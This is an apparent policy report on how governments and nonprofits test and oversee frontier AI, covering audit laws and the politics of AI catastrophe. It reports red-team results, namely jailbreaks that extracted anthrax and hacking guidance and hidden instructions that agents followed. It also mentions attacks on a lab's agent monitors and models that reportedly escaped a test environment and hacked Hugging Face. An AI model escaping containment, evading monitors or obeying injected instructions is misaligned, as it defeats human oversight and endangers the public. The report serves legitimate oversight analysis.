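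UK AISI's red team tests models' safeguards rather than their abilities. In a session The New York Times watched, four experts used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. The team also got hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT after about six hours. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. These results show that skilled attackers can get past the safeguards. They are weaker evidence of how much an amateur would gain, since an amateur might not find the right attack or be able to carry out the instructions.

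### CAISI's published findings

CAISI's most detailed public results concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

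CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission for any of this because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. CAISI's website also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June 2026, so the halt on publishing either did not apply to Chinese models or did not last.

Testing open-weight models also gives governments a delayed view of the frontier. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even without any lab's cooperation, an agency could learn roughly what the labs' public products could do half a year earlier, but this would be too late to prevent a dangerous release.

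The public can see less of CAISI's work on American models than of UK AISI's. Developers describe a model's abilities, risks and test results in a document called a system card. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. These are only two cards, and nobody seems to have counted across all of them. CAISI may report its findings privately or in classified form, and the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent show that it can find serious problems. But CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI, so one would expect it to find less.

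### What the evaluators do not get

The Institute for Progress describes a large gap in information between the companies and Washington. Competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier models secret, and officials get infrequent briefings that tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Even a good pre-release test leaves out several things that an evaluator would want:

- **Training details.** UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. They can see that a model behaves badly but may be unable to tell whether the cause lies in its data, its training or its instructions.
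- **Unreleased internal models.** A lab can use a model for months without planning to sell it, and an agreement built around releases might never bring that model to the testers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for this reason, according to METR's *Updates*.
- **Computing power.** Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt. A lab can afford to spend far more on one question than most government testers, so it can discover abilities that they miss.
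- **Use inside the lab.** Testers who receive only the model do not see how much research a company has handed over to it or how well the company watches it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, none of which would appear in an ordinary test of a model.

These omissions matter most for loss of control. Testers can learn a lot about whether a finished model could help someone with hacking or bioweapons by asking it to. Whether a lab is about to lose control of its own AI depends much more on what happens inside the company, often with models that nobody outside has seen.

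### METR's view from inside Anthropic

METR had much closer access to this information than the usual agreements allow. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing figures, headcounts, internal surveys and documents about how much research AI was doing without human help. It also interviewed about 15 important employees.

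METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

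An ordinary pre-release evaluation could not have produced this estimate, because METR counted three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier system card had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was one jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

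Access also let METR discount some dramatic evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a result that could easily have panicked a government that saw nothing else. METR treated it as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

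METR could also check the company's public statements. It compared Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In May, METR had reviewed the company's February report, also using non-public evidence, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey with poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

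Anthropic withheld a few items from METR that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics. Anthropic could also redact anything from the public version of the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including analysis of what might slow further progress. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether a conclusion depended on them. Readers can see that METR found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months and was not confident about this, but they cannot check its reasoning.

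Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing them to a few government experts with security clearances, who already handle more dangerous secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

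Anthropic chose to give METR access, and another lab could refuse. METR, a nonprofit, takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and tokens. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, so it may have been better equipped than CAISI for a study like this.

### Uneven access within one government

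When one agency has access to a model, the rest of the government may not learn what it found. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services from hackers, did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). UK AISI had already published its test results, so it knew more about the model from first-hand testing than CISA did.

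Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but without access the agency could not use it to search its own software for flaws. Axios could not establish why CISA lacked access. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, which may have slowed it down, and the White House's national cyber director was handling negotiations for civilian agencies. The NSA used the model even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a ban was not stopping every agency.

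CISA received full access in June, about two months after the announcement. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that even then, the national cyber director's office had not given the agency clear rules for using the model. Counting the agencies with access to a model would therefore overstate what the government can do with it.

### What governments know that labs do not

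Government experts sometimes have the advantage over labs. A lab can hire biologists and former weapons inspectors, but it cannot lawfully browse the state's nuclear secrets, so its staff may be unable to tell whether a model's plausible answer about a warhead is right. The US Energy Department's weapons scientists can tell, and they can write test questions whose answers appear in no public document. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile. In early tests the filter separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy.

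Governments also have intelligence about foreign AI projects, hostile hackers and terrorist groups. A lab may know that its model can help with a certain attack without knowing that anyone is planning one. UK AISI works with Britain's security agencies and employs former intelligence staff, while CAISI depends on other agencies for much of its weapons expertise and secret information. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

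This knowledge is mostly about misuse. No agency has decades of secret records on AI systems that resist human control, because no such systems existed until recently. Intelligence agencies could learn that a foreign lab had lost control of a model, and counterintelligence officers know a lot about deception by people. But the labs probably know more than any government about the technical question of whether a model's aims match its makers' wishes, because they have the models, the training records and most of the researchers.

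### Disclosure laws in the EU, California and New York

Three laws require companies to disclose some information that they can withhold in voluntary testing. The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure about training. Developers must document how they trained a model, including the data and computing power they used. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's main test for systemic risk, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also request the source code when it evaluates a model.

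The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A lab that used a new model only for its own research in California could probably avoid most of these duties, and METR's findings are most worrying for this kind of internal use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives officials more information about what happens inside labs. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the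 best source of information that companies would rather not disclose.

SB 53 also makes developers send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. This is the most useful requirement for loss of control. But companies write these summaries themselves, and their risk reporting can be flawed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it found one poorly supported and another too reassuring, even though Anthropic is more open to outside review than the law requires. An emergency management office without METR's access would have had trouble spotting either problem.

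New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Faster reporting would help officials respond to an accident more than it would help them anticipate one, since reports come only after something has gone wrong.

These laws don't give any agency the computing power to repeat a lab's tests, or entitle CAISI or UK AISI to access a model before release. The EU AI Office has the strongest right to information about training, but it probably has far fewer technical testers than UK AISI, which has no such right. The Office already gets technical help from METR.

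## Using outside auditors and industry bodies

A government that cannot hire enough AI experts can make labs pay for outside ones. Officials decide how much risk is acceptable, private organisations check whether each lab meets that standard, and officials read the reports. Private organisations can offer higher salaries than government and are not bound by civil service hiring rules. METR's fundraising suggests that some money for this work is already available outside government. In an explainer on the draft Great American AI Act, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private assessors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

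The labs seem willing to accept outside audits. In September 2026 their chief executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI went further that month and backed compulsory third-party audits, though it did not endorse the whole bill that contains them.

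### Three designs

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The draft Great American AI Act would create a national system in which CAISI licenses "independent verification organizations", called verifiers below. Demis Hassabis models his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

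| | Illinois SB 315 | Draft Great American AI Act | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | The developer, which hires the verifier | Mostly the industry |
| Who appoints | The developer | The developer, from organisations that CAISI has licensed | Undecided; the board would include independent experts |
| Who sees the results | State officials and the public, with redactions | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | Undecided; federal agencies would help with testing |
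| Who can stop a release | Nobody | Nobody | The body, once passing its tests is compulsory |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check whether a company obeys the law and follows its own safety framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a lab that promises little could get a clean report. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the lab may make them read on site and forbid note-taking. A lab that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

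The federal draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would also require an outside verifier to assess whether the lab's precautions are adequate. The verifier would report to CAISI twice a year, and within seven days if a new capability undermined an earlier finding. CAISI could revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. But the lab would not have to follow the verifier's recommendations, as Transformer notes, or get government approval before releasing a model.

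Obernolte and Trahan changed this in July, when they introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, even if the lab never planned to sell it.

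The bill would require licensed verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license the verifiers. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model, but could ignore the advice.

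The bill's effect on Illinois is unsettled. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new audit requirements on developers. An outline Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but a week later she had not published new bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary testing, in which labs would share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The testing body would develop its first tests with the labs, then write its own and keep them secret so that the labs could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger seemed serious enough.

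This design would give the body more power over releases than either of the others, but only after somebody decided that the tests worked. Hassabis does not say who would decide. If a board chosen by the labs did, the voluntary stage could last a long time. Dario Amodei would skip that stage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that could block releases from its first day. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA within days of Hassabis's essay.

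### Setting the goal

Officials would still have to define acceptable risk, and the current bill leaves much of that to the verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe means an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, by helping with a weapon, acting without human oversight or evading control.

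Suppose a verifier thinks a model will speed up cancer research but has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping control and killing a very large number of people. There is no accepted method for estimating that probability, and another honest verifier might say one in 100. Even if they agreed on the number, they would have to decide how many cured patients justify the risk. Voters might reasonably want elected officials to make that decision. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, but that would require someone in government who understands the probabilities.

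### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The main objection to relying on outside expertise is that a government without experts may also be unable to tell a good auditor from a bad one. The history of the Boeing 737 MAX partly supports this objection.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of that work. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that acted for the FAA. Boeing selected and paid them, and they reported to Boeing managers. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

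The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful but did not send the FAA any certification documents explaining the change. The FAA left much of the software's approval to Boeing. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false sensor readings on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

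The House transportation committee found problems at both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had also sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected to a decision.

The FAA had far more expertise than any AI agency has now, and it still missed the problem. Its engineers could have understood the danger of the stronger software, but those who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. An AI agency of 30 people would probably be easier to mislead, because fewer people might notice that information was missing.

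But Boeing's reviewers worked for Boeing, whereas Illinois forbids a lab and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the federal bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The Boeing case is therefore stronger evidence against letting labs certify themselves than against using outside auditors. Trump has encouraged something close to self-certification, which the Associated Press describes as "self-policing". American air travel also became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so delegation can work for a long time. However, aviation regulators could learn from each crash, which would be impossible after human extinction.

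Congress kept delegation after the crashes but tightened it. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA has to approve the individual employees who act for it. It also has to review the assumptions behind a critical new design feature before delegating that feature's certification.

### What a small expert team would have to do

A small government team could still supervise many outside assessors. At the FAA's ratio of about one official to 33 Boeing reviewers, CAISI's staff of roughly 30 could oversee 1,000 people. That is well over twice the 373 safety staff in Olson's count of the four labs. The team would be large enough on paper, but it would need to be able to:

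- turn "acceptable" risk into a standard that different assessors would apply in the same way;
- judge whether an assessor's methods work, and notice when they stop working, which took only months for some of UK AISI's hacking tests;
- repeat some assessments itself, which requires computing power and access to the models;
- learn quickly about changes that make an earlier assessment worthless, as the FAA failed to do with MCAS;
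- tell the Commerce Secretary within days whether a verifier's warning justifies suspending a model.

The draft only partly provides for repeat testing. CAISI could order another audit to check an earlier finding, but a second private auditor might use the same flawed method. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary demand a verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. An expert could learn a lot from these, though less than from testing the model.

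CAISI already has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. If Congress gave the licensing job to a new Under Secretary, that official would need to bring in CAISI's staff or hire a second team from the same small pool of experts.

Hassabis's comparison with FINRA implies that the government would need much more than a small core of staff. FINRA and the SEC, which supervises it, each have roughly 4,000 employees. A well-funded AI standards body could easily have several hundred staff. If CAISI stayed at 30, it would be overseeing a body that knew far more than it did and got most of its money from the labs.

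### Access and the choice of auditor

A lab can weaken an audit by limiting what the auditor sees. A legal right of access, which METR lacked at Anthropic, would help. But labs could still argue about what is "reasonably necessary" for an audit, the phrase used in both the Illinois law and the federal bill. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well, because it would give verifiers access to staff and systems as well as documents, and require them to report any significant limits.

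Labs could also drop auditors they dislike. In Illinois, the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, but the lab decides whom to hire the following year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A US public company that dismisses its financial auditor must disclose this within four business days, along with any recent disagreements over the accounts. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers has a similar rule.

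An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these incentives matter a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors re-measured some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. Because the reforms were introduced together, it is hard to say which had the most effect.

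The federal draft already allows CAISI to collect fees from large developers, so Congress could adopt a version of this by letting CAISI assign verifiers to labs and pay them from those fees. Checking the verifiers' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could take another reading from the same chimney.

Assigning verifiers would also require several good ones, and there may not be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have at least a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed one with room for a client. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are. If only two or three qualified, Commerce would hesitate to revoke a licence, because the labs might then have nobody to assess them. The work is also getting harder because, as Nat Purser, whose research institute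 supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press, it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks third-party audits are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X. His approach would stop labs from choosing their own assessors, but it would need many more government testers than CAISI has. Outside auditors are supposed to make up for that shortage.

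## How much attention politicians give to AI catastrophe

None of these audit systems can start until politicians spend time on them. A government can give a problem plenty of attention with little expertise in it, or the reverse. Attention here means the time, speeches, hearings and bills that politicians give to a problem, and expertise means understanding how the problem works.

In the US Congress, interest in AI exceeds knowledge of it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff often tell him their boss wants to "do something on AI" but has given them no other direction, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which was founded in 1972 and wrote about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it. A team of more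 than 100 at Congress's audit office now does some of that work, but company briefings supply much of the rest.

In December 2025, UK AISI warned that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", as the Labour peer Lord Hunt noted in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. But AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue to Andy Burnham when he became Prime Minister in July 2026, according to a Financial Times assessment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Four months later, a letter from UK AISI and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions changed his priorities. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point.

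### Counts of American lawmakers

*What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, January 2026) was the first count of what members of Congress say about advanced AI. Roe had Claude research every member's public statements and had an OpenAI model score them. About 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from another 151. The post names 21 members. Seven of them seemed to worry mainly about losing a race to China, and the other 14 had shown at least some concern about safety.

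Ten months later, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, about 30% of the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Claude graded the members, and Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade but fewer in the House, so the Senate figure is more reliable.

Some of the increase is surely real, but the two counts are too different to show how much. Roe looked for members who took AGI seriously, while Amram looked for concern about catastrophic risk, which a member can have without believing that AGI is near. An election also changed the membership between the two counts.

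Counts like these also measure what politicians want the public to hear. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted 256 members of Congress by their general attitude to AI and then asked them whether they agreed. Several Democratic offices objected to the label "critical", and about a dozen Democrats moved out of that category, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. In the final version, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. This split is a poor measure of attention to catastrophe, because much of the criticism concerned jobs, electricity bills and chatbots used by children. Membership of Congress's AI caucuses is an even poorer measure, because joining shows only an interest in AI. About 100 members had joined one, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing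 or Using Artificial Intelligence*.

Hearings about AI catastrophe are hard to count because their titles may not mention it. Searching titles for "extinction" or "loss of control" would miss "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which the House committee on competition with China held in June 2025. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a rogue AI army, according to the transcript from US Congress (2025). Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

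It is just as easy to overestimate how much attention politicians give to AI catastrophe, because a meeting about AI may cover other problems too. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members voiced fears of destruction, but they also discussed AI-generated pornography and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office.

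Congress's interest also comes in bursts. In 2023 and 2024 the Senate held three closed briefings for all senators and nine forums on AI. Little followed until Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. One exception was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that September. The bill would have the Energy Department collect data on loss-of-control scenarios and would bar developers from deploying advanced models that did not meet its criteria, PYMNTS reported.

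The biggest burst of attention came in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment over the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Dozens of lawmakers were soon promoting proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. But The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported on 14 September that the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign, and that no major bill was close to passing.

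### What campaigners learned in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to ban superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of its meetings with lawmakers. One of its policy advisers briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. According to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, about 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks. A staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that the recipes weren't very good. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

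By February 2026 the adviser had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that many of those briefed were surprised that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. The same account quotes an American campaigner who met a member of Congress unaware that the inner workings of language models are hard to interpret.

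ControlAI asked everyone it briefed to sign a short statement. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but about a third of those briefed by May 2025 did. A year later the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster. When ControlAI met politicians who had not already supported the statement, close to half signed afterwards. The later figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

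Half is a high rate for such an alarming message, but signing committed politicians to little. The statement's first sentence says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, so signatories repeat that view without giving their own estimate. It then calls for the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which a loyal Labour MP could easily support. The people who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. After the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing colleagues, so some later signatories may have signed more because they trusted a colleague than because the argument convinced them.

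The 93 Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 7% of MPs had signed. Ministers, who decide much more than backbenchers, were hearing mostly from companies. According to lgonza's post, British transparency records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because many of the company meetings were probably about investment or data centres and ControlAI was mainly approaching backbenchers.

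In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, so this one mostly puts pressure on ministers.

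### Risk registers and national strategies

Official documents change more slowly than speeches, so they show whether a concern has reached the civil service. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register treated AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and did not assess a loss-of-control scenario as it assessed pandemics and power cuts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

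China's documents are more explicit. An AI safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of its internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A version released a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control. These documents are better evidence that officials are paying attention to the danger than that anyone has the staff or power to prevent it.

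### Official positions in late 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want the strictest policy of any prominent American politicians. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they unveiled on 23 September, defines superintelligence in two ways:

- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so;
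- a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The bill would ban both permanently. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

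The first definition is very broad and might cover systems that already exist. On the day Sanders announced his plans for the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and its president said it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The new agency would have expert advisers to help decide whether a given model met the definition, but it would also have to monitor frontier models, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That would take many more specialists than CAISI has.

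On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads Trump's new AI task force, called the technology a national security issue but opposed a pause because other countries would keep building, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. His position complicates the argument in The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) that governments become more willing to restrict AI once they treat it as a security problem, because a security official mainly worried about China may want fewer restrictions.

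Trump sounded more cautious by November. The day after meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Four days before Trump's remark, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not propose slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are not acting as though policy has changed. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model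 to be "fully self-training".

Burnham's position is somewhere between Sanders' and Trump's. He wants other governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but he has not adopted Sobel's ban. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of public services, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement gives no separate figure for testing.

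### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. This will first affect which issues Congress pays attention to, because the majority party chairs the committees, chooses the hearings and can issue subpoenas. Before the election, House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI if they won, according to the Hindustan Times article. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, according to its paper *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

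Passing laws will be harder. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Amram's 42 senators are also well short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get through the Senate. Members who have mentioned catastrophe might still vote against a safety bill, and others might vote for one. Amram is optimistic about action in 2027, partly because Trump has never been firmly committed to particular policies and could change his mind if enough voters wanted him to.

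Voters did not give Congress clear instructions about AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argues that AI did not seem to have decided the results outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

### The labs' attention and the question of sincerity

Lab leaders have talked about catastrophe for longer than most politicians, and in more detail. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement that ControlAI shows to parliamentarians. Leaders of American labs have been publishing essays on AI's dangers since 2024. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) collects fourteen such voices and finds no Chinese equivalent. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow down improvements in AI capabilities, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed.

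The small share of lab employees who work on safety suggests less concern. Politicians are open to the same criticism because Congress provides so little money for CAISI.

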